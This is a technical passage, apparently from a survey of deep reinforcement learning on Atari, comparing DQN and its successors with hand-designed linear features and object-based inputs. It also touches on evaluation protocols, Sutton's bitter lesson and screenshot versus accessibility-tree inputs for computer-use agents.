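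Replay memory and target copies are both still in use. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with the convolution layers of 2015, a memory of a million records and a new target copy every 10,000 decisions. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tested standard algorithms without any stored experience. Their median performance over 58 Atari games stayed close to random play, and they learned again once they had the memory again. The paper also presents a way to learn from each experience once and then discard it, so replay is a practical remedy but not strictly necessary.

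### The results of 2013 and 2015

The 2013 network played seven games. The table compares its average scores with those of the linear agents and a human expert who had practised each game for about two hours. The "Best linear" column gives the best result from the previous section's hand-made feature sets, excluding the contingency features, which have their own column.

| Game | Random | Best linear | Contingency | DQN | Human |
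|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both kinds of linear agent on every game, and beat the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It is usually described as outperforming earlier methods on six of the seven games. The exception is Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method with a hand-engineered object detector scored 1,720 in its best game and DQN scored 1,075 in its best. On Seaquest, DQN's human-normalized score is only about 0.06.

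The 2015 version had three convolution layers and 512 hidden units, or about 1.69 million parameters for four actions. Mnih and colleagues trained it on 49 games, for the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each. It did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Each game had its own network, trained from scratch, so the Breakout network could not use anything the Pong network had learned about balls. These results alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the learned features and how much from longer training and other choices.

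DQN failed almost completely at Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player scores nothing until a long series of correct moves leads to a key in the first room. If every reward is 0, a network that outputs 0 for every screen satisfies the Bellman equation perfectly, so the update rule has no error to correct. Until the agent starts to score, nothing trains the filters to detect the ladders, the skulls or the key.

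### Later records

Later agents still learned from the screen, but added other training signals, better exploration or memory. By 2020 the strongest of them beat the human reference score on 51 or 52 of the 57 standard games. Google DeepMind (2020) names four games on which all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Solaris and Skiing.

Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games. It adds a bonus to the score for reaching screens unlike those it has seen before, so it has an error to learn from even when the score stays at 0. It trains 32 policies that differ in the size of this bonus and in the discount γ, and learns which to use for each game. The discount matters in Skiing, where the agent learns only at the end how much time it lost by missing gates. A reward 1,000 steps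 away counts for 0.00004 of its value with γ = 0.99, and for 0.90 with γ = 0.9999.

This took a lot of play. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion to do so on Skiing, which is about 41 years at the console's normal speed. Badia and colleagues also counted the best score reached during training, not the last. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that needed far less experience. After 1 billion frames, MEME scored 87,793 at Bank Heist, against 17,274 for Agent57 after 90 billion, though it was still well behind Agent57 at Alien.

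Since then, much of the progress has been in reducing the computation that training needs. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark, 2025) reports an agent called BTR, a descendant of DQN, that trains on 200 million frames within 12 hours on a desktop computer. This is the same 38 days of play that DQN had, and BTR reaches an IQM of 7.6. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) adds a memory of the last 160 observations, and the resulting agent, BTR + RISE, has an IQM 35.6% higher than BTR's. The memory stores each screen as 512 numbers from a fixed network that had been trained to classify photographs. These features helped even though photographs have little in common with Atari screens, but the agent did much worse without the features trained on the game's own reward.

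Clark and colleagues list scores after 200 million frames for several agents. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* presents DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, most of them outside Atari.

| Game | Human | DQN | BTR + RISE | DreamerV3 | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15 | 16 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
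| Breakout | 30 | 92 | 509 | 384 | 521 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 3,432 | 12,923 | 24,079 | 25,159 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 2,803 | 332,399 | 441,763 | 843,494 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 1,852 | 2,890 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | −45 | 0 | 0 | 236 |

BTR + RISE's human-normalized score is about 40 times the reference player's at Asterix and zero at Montezuma's Revenge. Averages across games hide such differences. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent called LBC has a mean score above 10,000% of the human score, yet agents remain far behind the human world records.

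The update rule can also be learned. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replace the hand-written loss with a network. The network learned how an agent should adjust its policy and predictions by using data from many agents playing the 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule also worked on other games.

Some agents for the hardest games now learn features without waiting for a score. Lintunen and Machado introduced one, Wayfarer, in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026). One of its networks learns to work out from two screens which action the agent took between them. This favours features of whatever the agent controls, which Bellemare, Veness and Bowling had to build a special predictor to obtain. Wayfarer uses these features to derive skills that last many steps, and it practises them whether or not they earn points. In Private Eye, a single skill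 took the agent to an important object that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach one step at a time.

On ten of the hardest games, Wayfarer has an IQM of 0.65 after 200 million frames. This is the best result so far for an agent that learns from a single running game, but it is below the human reference. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes within the first fifth of its training, but it never got a positive score.

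## How much of the early success came from the learned features?

DQN scored far higher than the linear agents, but it also trained for longer. The linear agents played 5,000 games of at most five minutes each, or no more than 90 million frames in total, while the 2015 DQN trained on 200 million. DQN's designers had also made many choices about the network's input, the actions it could take and what counted as a reward.

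### The human choices in a pixel agent

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues wrote that they gave their network no game-specific information and no hand-designed visual features, but they had preprocessed the images. They removed the colour, which saved computation but can make different objects look alike. They also shrank the screen and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, roughly the playing area, only because their graphics-card software needed square images. The standard method today, which Delfosse and colleagues follow, shrinks the whole screen to 84 by 84 instead.

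Some Atari games draw an object only on every other frame, because 1970s television screens glowed long enough to hide the gaps, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). The 2015 DQN takes the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames, because such objects could otherwise vanish from its input.

*Frame skipping* means that the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Running the game takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play about four times as many games in the same computing time. Skipping also reduces the number of decisions before a reward arrives. A point 100 frames from now is 25 decisions away, so with γ = 0.99 it counts for 0.78 of a point instead of 0.37.

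With frame skipping, the four stacked images the network receives span about a quarter of a second. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the stack as a short-term memory. The designers chose its length, and the network learns only how to use it.

*Reward clipping* turns every gain in score into +1 and every loss into −1. Naddaf's best learning rates for Asterix and Freeway differed by a factor of 30,000, and clipping puts rewards from all games on the same scale so that a single learning rate can work. It has no effect in Pong, but it changes the task in other games because an agent earns more reward for collecting two 1-point prizes than for one 1,000-point prize.

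Two further choices use knowledge about the particular game. Many of the 18 joystick actions do the same thing in a given game, and the 2015 DQN could choose only from the *minimal action set*, which leaves out the duplicates. Its designers also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, even if the game continued. The target for the last action before a death then includes no future reward, so the network learns to treat losing any life as losing all later points.

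Convolution also builds in an assumption, because sharing a filter's weights across the screen makes sense only if a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. Machado (2016) points out in *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL* that the filters are also about the size of a typical Atari object.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, retrained DQN with different settings for frame skipping, frame stacking, the action set and the loss of a life. Each had a large effect on scores.

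### Stricter tests, and what is standard now

An Atari game without added randomness always responds to the same actions in the same way, so an agent can score well without any useful features. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally changes an action, all without interpreting the screen. After 50 million frames it scored 6,909 at Asterix, about twice DQN's 3,501.

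The 2015 DQN began each game with up to 30 idle actions to discourage memorizing, but after that the game still ran the same way every time. Machado and colleagues instead proposed *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action rather than taking the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's score at Asterix fell to 308, close to random play, while DQN still scored 3,123. DQN's results therefore did not depend on memorized sequences.

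The table compares the 2015 protocol with the one Machado and colleagues used and with current practice, mostly as Castro describes it.

| Choice | DQN in 2015 | Machado and colleagues | Common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Idle actions at the start | Sticky actions | Idle start, with or without sticky actions |
| End of a training episode | Loss of a life | End of the game | Either |
| Actions | Minimal set | All 18 | Minimal set |
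| Reported score | Best version during training | Average of the last 100 training games | Average during training |

Machado and colleagues also asked researchers to tune their methods on some games and test them on others. Castro finds that this practice has become less common.

The standard libraries differ on whether losing a life ends an episode. It does in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine. Farama's *Environments* documents two versions of each game, with and without sticky actions, and describes the one without as the most popular.

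Recent papers mix these options. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sticky actions but treats a lost life as the end of an episode, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls the standard Atari convention. Delfosse and colleagues follow that convention but do not use sticky actions. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), two pieces of software each skipped four frames, so the agent made a decision once every 16 frames. Scores for the same game in two papers may therefore come from rather different tasks.

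### Adding DQN's assumptions to a linear learner

Liang and colleagues wanted to know how much of DQN's success came from assumptions built into its network and how much from the features it learned. They singled out the assumptions that relative positions matter more than absolute ones, that recent frames matter as well as the current one, and that small patches of pixels form objects. They added these three assumptions one at a time to a linear learner with fixed features, trained with Sarsa(λ).

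Their first feature set, B-PROS (Basic Pairwise Relative Offsets in Space), starts from the tile-and-colour features of Basic. Unlike BASS, it merges all pairs of these features that have the same colours and the same offset, so one feature might mean "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel" anywhere on the screen.

Suppose the ball in Pong is two tiles to the left of the agent's paddle and one tile above it. This can happen at 13 different heights. BASS has a separate feature for each height, so the agent must learn 13 times that it should move up. B-PROS has a single feature for all of them, so what the agent learns at the top of the screen also applies at the bottom. DQN has the same advantage because each convolution filter uses the same weights across the screen.

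An offset can be up to 13 tiles up or down and 15 left or right, which makes 27 × 31 = 837 offsets for each of the 128 × 128 ordered pairs of colours. Nearly half of these combinations are duplicates, because yellow below red is the same as red above yellow. Removing the duplicates and adding the Basic features gives B-PROS 6,885,440 features.

Liang and colleagues tested B-PROS under the earlier linear agents' protocol. They trained it for 5,000 games with all 18 actions, then stopped the learning and measured its average score over 499 games. They repeated the whole procedure 24 times. B-PROS scored 4.9 in Pong, a typical win of 20 to 15, where BASS had scored −19.0. It beat Basic, BASS, DISCO and LSH in 41 of 53 games. Some of the gain in Pong may come from better learning settings, because Liang and colleagues tuned theirs on nine games that included Pong, and the earlier researchers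 had not tuned on it.

For the next two steps, they trained their agents much as Mnih and colleagues had trained DQN, with 200 million frames, the minimal action set and idle actions at the start of each episode, but they did not end an episode when the agent lost a life. B-PROS scored 10.9 in Pong under this second protocol, so the changes in training alone raised its score by six points.

B-PROST adds offsets in time by comparing the colours in the current tiles with those five frames earlier. If a white pixel is now one tile to the left of where a white pixel was, the ball is probably moving left. The order of the two colours matters, so there are no duplicates to remove, and the total rises to 20,598,848 features. B-PROST scored 18.9 in Pong and had a higher average score than B-PROS in 40 of 49 games.

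Blob-PROST improves object detection. It groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a *blob*, allowing for small gaps, and records only the blob's centre on a finer grid of 4 by 7 pixel tiles. It then computes the same offsets in space and time between blobs. This gives 114,702,400 possible features, most of which never occur.

| Features | Number | Pong after 5,000 games | Pong after 200 million frames |
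|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28,672 | −19.2 | |
| BASS | 3.2 million | −19.0 | |
| B-PROS | 6.9 million | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| B-PROST | 20.6 million | | 18.9 |
| Blob-PROST | 114.7 million | | 20.1 |
| DQN | learned | | 18.9 |

The last step improved results less consistently than the other two. Blob-PROST was significantly better than B-PROST in 23 of the 49 games and significantly worse in 14. The average score rose from 3,609 to 6,947 in Q\*bert but fell from 8,929 to 4,401 in Asterix. Liang and colleagues suspect that the program was merging separate objects in Asterix into one blob.

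A Pong screen can contain as few as six blobs, which activate at most 63 features: 6 for the blobs themselves, 21 for pairs on the current screen (counting each blob paired with itself) and 36 for pairs across time. Someone could list every term behind a single move, each a simple description of one or two patches of colour. The whole policy would still be far too large to read, and a blob may be a digit of the score rather than a paddle.

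### Blob-PROST against DQN

Comparing the two agents fairly was difficult because Mnih and colleagues had published only one training run per game. They had also tested their agent every 4 million frames and reported the score of the best version, which can hide a later collapse. Liang and colleagues saw such collapses in Up 'n Down, where many Blob-PROST runs improved steadily and then suddenly lost most of their score. The best of the 24 runs finished with 41,258 points, and the median was 3,717. Liang and colleagues reported scores at the end of training, so their averages include such failures.

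The comparison used 24 runs of Blob-PROST but only one DQN score per game, because rerunning DQN many times would have taken too much computation. Blob-PROST's middle run beat DQN in 21 of 49 games, and in three more the difference was not statistically significant. Its best run beat DQN in 32 games.

If both agents were equally good, Blob-PROST's middle run would win about half the time, so 21 wins out of 49 is quite close. The best of its 24 runs would win about 24 times out of 25, or about 47 of the 49 games, but it won only 32. In the other 17 games, none of the 24 runs beat DQN's single run, while all 24 beat it in only six games. DQN's scores were reported for its best version, which probably explains part of this imbalance but is unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

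| Game | Blob-PROST, average | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 3,390 | 328 |
| Gravitar | 1,232 | 307 |
| Krull | 8,334 | 3,805 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 778 | 0 |
| Breakout | 47 | 401 |
| Atlantis | 19,347 | 85,641 |
| Star Gunner | 1,228 | 57,997 |

Liang and colleagues offer some guesses about why each method does better in certain games. DQN does well in shooting games, perhaps because it can represent velocities and predict where objects will be. It also does well when the layout of the whole screen matters, as with the wall in Breakout. Features that describe pairs of objects capture such layouts poorly. Blob-PROST does better in some games where points are rare, perhaps because the error signal is too weak for DQN to learn features and a policy at the same time, while Blob-PROST starts with its features.

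Blob-PROST also needed much less computation than DQN. On the same ordinary processor, it made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, depending on the game, while DQN made about 5. At those speeds, Blob-PROST would take between a day and a half and eight days to process 200 million frames, and DQN would take nearly four months. A graphics card reduces DQN's time to about a week.

Liang and colleagues concluded that Blob-PROST was competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. Machado and colleagues later ran both agents on 60 games under their stricter protocol, with 24 runs for Blob-PROST and 5 for DQN. After 200 million frames, each was better in an equal number of games. The scores along the way differed much more:

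| Frames | Pong, Blob-PROST | Pong, DQN | Star Gunner, Blob-PROST | Star Gunner, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.8 | −15.9 | 1,002 | 603 |
| 50 million | 10.9 | 12.2 | 1,014 | 1,492 |
| 100 million | 12.6 | 15.2 | 1,058 | 11,591 |
| 200 million | 14.5 | 15.1 | 1,108 | 39,270 |

At 10 million frames, DQN was ahead of Blob-PROST in fewer than a fifth of the games. Machado and colleagues attribute its slow start partly to having to learn features before it can use them. In Pong, DQN caught up but gained little from learning its own features. In Star Gunner, Blob-PROST stopped improving almost at once, while DQN was still improving rapidly at the end of training. The learned features probably matter there, although the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

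### What the designed features taught

For many Atari games, then, an agent could gain most of DQN's advantage over the early linear agents without learning new features for each game. Features describing the relative positions of patches of colour and their movement over the last twelfth of a second were enough, provided the agent trained for as long as DQN did. This also applies to Atari games that nobody has tried yet.

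Ironically, researchers learned this lesson by going back to designing features by hand. DQN's scores had shown only that its network found some features that worked. The researchers could see how much each assumption helped because they added one at a time and could say in words what they had added. They still needed DQN as a guide, because they took all three assumptions from the structure of its network.

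Agents that rely on different cues can play equally well, so the matching scores do not prove that DQN uses the same features as Blob-PROST.

### Where fixed features fell behind

Fixed linear features did not keep up with later networks. After the same 200 million frames, BTR + RISE scores about 11 times as much as Blob-PROST at Breakout, nearly 3 times as much at Ms. Pac-Man and about 75 times as much at Asterix. One exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where BTR + RISE scores nothing.

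In 2016, Machado took the higher scores of DQN's successors as a sign that they were learning better features, and described fixed features as an intermediate step. But the successors also changed the learning algorithm, so their scores alone do not show how much the features contributed.

It would also have been impractical for designers to move from pairs of blobs to groups of three, such as a ball, a paddle and a gap in the wall. A screen of Battle Zone can contain 412 blobs, which form about 85,000 pairs and 11.6 million groups of three. A program that checked every group on every frame would lose the speed that made Blob-PROST attractive, and a designer would have to know the game to keep only the useful groups. A network can learn to respond to a few useful combinations without listing the rest.

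## Do agents given objects learn faster or play better than agents given pixels?

Blob-PROST used patches of colour because its designers had no reliable general way to find the objects on an Atari screen. Researchers now have better tools for finding objects, so they can directly compare agents given a list of objects with agents given pixels. How well an agent does with the list depends heavily on how it describes the objects' positions.

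### Where the list of objects comes from

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that turns an Atari game into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and colour. The library can work from the image or the console's memory.

The image method relies on Atari games drawing most objects in a few fixed colours. For each type of object, a person writes down its colours and where it can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so OCAtari tells them apart with a rule that the paddle always stays inside a certain rectangle.

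Reading the console's 128 bytes of memory is about 50 times faster than the image method, but someone has to decode the bytes for each game. To decode them, a person, a random program or a trained DQN agent plays while the image method tracks the objects, and scripts look for bytes that change with each object's position. Researchers can also alter a byte and see what changes on the screen. Many bytes are harder to decode because, for example, some positions in River Raid combine an anchor point with an offset, and other games pack an object's type, orientation and offset into a single byte. By 2023, Delfosse and colleagues had decoded 44 games.

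Compared with the image method on seven games, the memory method had an average F1 score of 94%. The F1 score penalizes both missed and invented objects. Some of the disagreements aren't errors. For example, the memory method keeps track of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man while they blink off the screen. Two neural networks that discover objects without labels scored 31% and 77% on the same games.

Missing objects are a bigger problem than misplaced ones. The memory of Ms. Pac-Man contains no description of the maze, so OCAtari's list of objects includes the ghosts but not the walls.

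A general-purpose vision network needs less preparation. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) mark the important objects in 6 to 12 frames of a game, and a network trained on natural images finds the same objects in every other frame. The network has trouble separating identical objects and can't describe walls, so their agent also receives the screen. The network represents each object with 2,048 unnamed numbers, so an agent's input can consist of objects and still be unreadable to people.

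### Absolute and relative positions

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on object positions in eight games and reported that these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. They used only three runs per game. Derstroff and colleagues later made a larger comparison and got a different result.

They trained every agent with PPO on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five runs per game. OCAtari supplied the type, position and velocity of each object. One kind of object agent used a simple network that takes all the objects as one long list in a fixed order. The other used a *transformer*, which processes each object with the same weights and combines information across objects. The table gives the IQM of the human-normalized scores.

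| Input | Convolutional network | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | | |
| Objects, absolute positions | | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Objects, relative positions | | 0.77 | 1.10 |

When the objects' positions were absolute, meaning measured from a corner of the screen, both object agents did worse than the pixel agent, even though they didn't have to learn to find the objects. The shortfall is clear for the transformer, which had a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the pixel agent.

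The relative version, which Derstroff and colleagues call ORCA, measures everything from one chosen object, the *anchor*. If object i has position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, and the anchor has position pₐ and velocity vₐ, the agent receives

relative position = pᵢ − pₐ

relative velocity = vᵢ − vₐ

In the Atari games, the anchor is whatever the player controls. When the anchor can also turn, as in one of the other tests, the method rotates the result so that the anchor always faces the same way.

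In Asterix, the player moves between platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Each position below gives the platform's number, then the horizontal position. The player should move right when it is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), and also when it is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9).

(1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5)

(3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5)

An agent given relative positions gets the same numbers in the two situations and learns the response once, while an agent given absolute positions gets different numbers and has to learn the same response twice. Shifting the whole scene by any amount b also leaves the relative positions unchanged, because (pᵢ + b) − (pₐ + b) = pᵢ − pₐ.

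The relative list contains less information than the absolute one, since it leaves out where the player is on the screen. A network could learn to subtract the player's position itself, but it would have to discover from the score alone that this is useful, and 40 million frames were apparently not enough for that. Ten years earlier, Liang and colleagues had similarly found that relative offsets improved their linear agents.

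### Results game by game

The relative transformer had a higher average score than the pixel agent in only four of the 13 games. The pixel agent was ahead in eight, in some of them by very little, and the two tied in Freeway. The averages across games make the relative transformer's advantage look more consistent than it was.

| Game | Pixels | Absolute, transformer | Relative, transformer | Relative, simple network |
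|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,800 | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,265 |
| Gopher | 1,149 | 2,866 | 7,985 | 6,808 |
| Breakout | 205 | 323 | 330 | 193 |
| Tennis | −6 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Space Invaders | 735 | 424 | 513 | 488 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,907 | 217 | 2,449 | 3,643 |
| Amidar | 578 | 105 | 195 | 347 |

The relative transformer has the higher IQM because its wins were large. It reached normalized scores of about 26 in Asterix and 3.6 in Gopher, two of the pixel agent's weaker games. Its scores also varied a lot between runs. In Gopher, the standard deviation was 13,564, well above the average score.

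Asterix is the game that best illustrates relative positions, yet they raised the simple network's score there only from 1,226 to 1,265. One likely reason is that the network has separate weights for each place in the list of objects. After learning to collect a cauldron that is fifth in the list, it may have to learn this again for one that is sixth. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list after training, the simple network lost 85% to 93% of its performance, while the transformer lost almost nothing.

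Agents given pixels did best in Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, where the player follows a maze or a grid of paths. This may be because the object list leaves out the walls. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that in Pong the relative transformer needed to know where its paddle was on the screen. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simple network scored 18 with the same relative input.

Relative positions also made the object agents more robust to changes in the games. Derstroff and colleagues used a tool called HackAtari to alter ten of the games after training, for instance by hiding the opponent in Pong. The transformer lost 30% of its performance with absolute positions and 4% with relative ones, while the pixel agent lost 7%.

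Shifting the whole picture slightly cut the pixel agent's performance by 88%. The agent's convolutional filters detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen, but the next layer has a separate weight for each location, so a ball that appears a few pixels further along activates different weights. The agents given relative positions were essentially unaffected, because shifting everything by the same amount leaves those positions unchanged.

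### Someone still has to choose the anchor

In another test, a simulated game of tag, the agent had to catch a moving target among five distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per game when positions were relative to the player and 20.7 when they were relative to the target. It made 1.4 when they were relative to a fixed landmark and 0.7 when they were relative to a distractor, no better than the 1.8 it made with absolute positions. The landmark result makes sense because measuring from an object that never moves only subtracts a constant from every position.

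So the gain comes from a person knowing which object matters. For table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball as the anchor. Of 50,000 goals, the relative transformer conceded only 73 to the same network with absolute positions. They haven't yet found a way to choose the anchor automatically. They also assume the object list is perfect, which is reasonable when it is decoded from Atari memory but not when it comes from a camera.

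Training with objects takes less computing time than training with pixels because the game doesn't have to draw the screen. In JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes with objects and in just under an hour with pixels.

### Objects found in the image

Zhang and colleagues tested their detected objects on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play per game. They started from STORM, an agent with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next so that the policy can practise on its predictions. Such models usually learn by reconstructing the screen, so large backgrounds dominate the error. In Hollow Knight, a visually complex modern game, STORM reproduced the scenery but left out the enemy the player was fighting.

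Adding objects raised the mean human-normalized score over 26 Atari games from 114.2% to 134.8%, but the median only from 42.5% to 43.8%. The agent with objects did better in 18 games and worse in seven, and more than half of the rise in the mean came from Krull. In the 13 games where the vision network could find everything important, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13, it rose from 80.8% to 83.4%. Objects therefore seem to help when the vision network works, although Krull is one of the games where it did and inflates the difference between the two groups.

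In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) gave their agent objects that a network had learned to find without labeled frames. On two simulated robot tasks, the agent learned about as fast as a similar algorithm that processed the whole image. They expect more difficulty in realistic scenes, because such networks are still poor at dividing those into objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) keeps the pixels but blanks out everything that isn't part of an object, which made the agents more robust to visual changes.

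### Learning speed in simulated robot control

The longest-running comparisons of the two kinds of input use simulated robots. The simulator can give an agent either the robot's *state*, meaning quantities such as joint angles and speeds, or camera images. In *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the image input is three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. The frames may still not show everything in the state, since one limb can hide another.

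The table compares agents trained both ways on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. The acrobot is a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing upright, and the dog is a body with dozens of joints.

| Task | Agent | From state | From images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | TD-MPC2 | 584 | 197 |
| Acrobot | DreamerV3 | 230 | 121 |
| Acrobot | MR.Q | 567 | 287 |
| Dog, standing | MR.Q | 967 | 216 |
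| Dog, running | MR.Q | 569 | 60 |

The image scores, measured after a million simulation steps, come from *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026). *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) lists the state scores of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, and MR.Q's come from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Different teams ran the image and state versions, so small differences mean little. In *NASDAQ* (2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues reran MR.Q on the running dog from state, and it scored 300, still five times its score from images.

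The gap used to be wider. One standard remedy, used since about 2020, is *image augmentation*. Each time the agent learns from a stored image, the program first shifts the image at random by a few pixels. The reward and the action stay the same, so the network learns to give nearly the same value to an image and its shifted copies instead of memorizing exact pixels. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which an agent learns to operate an instrument for studying crystals, compares two algorithms with and without random shifts, and the shifts clearly helped both.

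Derstroff and colleagues took their shifted-picture test from this line of research but didn't train their pixel agent on shifted images. If they had, the agent would probably have lost much less than 88%.

World models help by letting the agent learn at every step, even when it scores nothing, by comparing its predictions with what happens. DreamerV3 trains its policy on predicted sequences, while MR.Q uses prediction only to form better features.

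Scores on the standing dog task roughly show how agents that learn from images have improved. After a million steps each, DrQ-v2, which relies on augmentation, scores 43, DreamerV3 61, TD-MPC2 117 and MR.Q 216. DR.Q, the new agent in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, scores 700. Making the dog run is still hard, and DR.Q scores only 118 on that task. The DR.Q experiments left out easy tasks, such as balancing a pole, because image agents already score close to the maximum on them.

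Better network design has also helped. Kim and colleagues kept a standard algorithm with random shifts and changed mainly the network, adding layers that keep its internal values within a stable range. Their agent learned from images to solve or nearly solve all three tasks for a simulated hand, which include opening doors and using a hammer, within a million frames. Earlier image agents often needed more than five million frames and some of the robot's state. On the seven hardest locomotion tasks, though, their agent still lagged behind agents trained from state.

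State input can cause problems when its quantities have different ranges. Liu and colleagues studied an agent that learns features by predicting the next state. Quantities with a large range dominated its prediction error, so it neglected those with a small range, and it scored only 66 on the running-dog task. The linear Pong agent had a similar problem with units. Pixels avoid this problem because they all share one scale.

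### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use increasing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In chess and Go, large-scale search and learning beat programs that encoded what experts knew. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features overtook hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge helps at first, but argued that it tends to stop helping as computers get faster, by which time researchers have spent years on it.

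The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later with *A Better Lesson*. Brooks pointed out that the successful vision networks contain much human design, such as convolution, and that a network without convolution would need vastly more computation. He also wanted to count the cost of human labour, data and electricity.

The Atari results give each of them some support. Subtracting the player's position uses the kind of knowledge Brooks had in mind, and it doubled the transformer's score with equal training. Random shifts are another example, since a person decided that moving the image a few pixels shouldn't matter.

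Sutton can point out that agents given absolute object positions, which took the most human work to extract, did worse than agents given pixels. More training and better general algorithms have also improved pixel agents' scores. After 200 million frames, BTR + RISE scores about 1.5 times as high as the relative transformer does after 40 million at Asterix, and about five times as high at Ms. Pac-Man. This isn't a fair test of the inputs, because the relative transformer had a fifth of the training and an older learning algorithm. But Sutton's claim is about progress over decades, and an experiment limited to 40 million frames can't refute it.

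The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Sutton accepts convolution in his essay. He warns against knowledge that someone has to supply again for every problem. Knowing how to decode a game's memory is clearly knowledge of that kind. Relative positions are harder to classify, because the subtraction is the same everywhere but the anchor isn't. The vision network of Zhang and colleagues already replaces most of the decoding with something learned from other images, roughly as Sutton would predict.

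### Screenshots and structured text

General-purpose AI models that operate software can likewise be given either a screenshot or structured text such as the *accessibility tree*, a list of buttons, fields and labels that computers provide for screen readers.

Agents did clearly better with text than with images in 2024. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks that Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced that year, GPT-4 completed about 12% of the tasks from the text of the accessibility tree, while the version of GPT-4 that could process images completed about 5% from screenshots alone. On BALROG, a set of games that Davide Paglieri and colleagues published the same year, several models played worse when they received images as well as text.

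Structured text's lead over screenshots on OSWorld did not last. Anthropic reported 14.9% from screenshots alone for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and about 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year later on a corrected version of the benchmark. These figures don't compare the two inputs directly, because they don't show how the newer models would do with text, but they do show that screenshots are less of an obstacle than they were. Like OCAtari's list for Ms. Pac-Man, structured text may also leave out what the user can plainly see if a programmer forgot to label a button or the program draws its own graphics.

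## Do maps of important pixels explain why an agent acts?

When an agent's input is a list of objects, researchers can measure how much each object's position affects the agent's choice. For an agent that learns from pixels, the same measurement covers thousands of brightness values, so researchers display the result as a picture called a *saliency map*. It marks the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output, usually with a coloured overlay on the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists these maps among the main ways to explain single actions.

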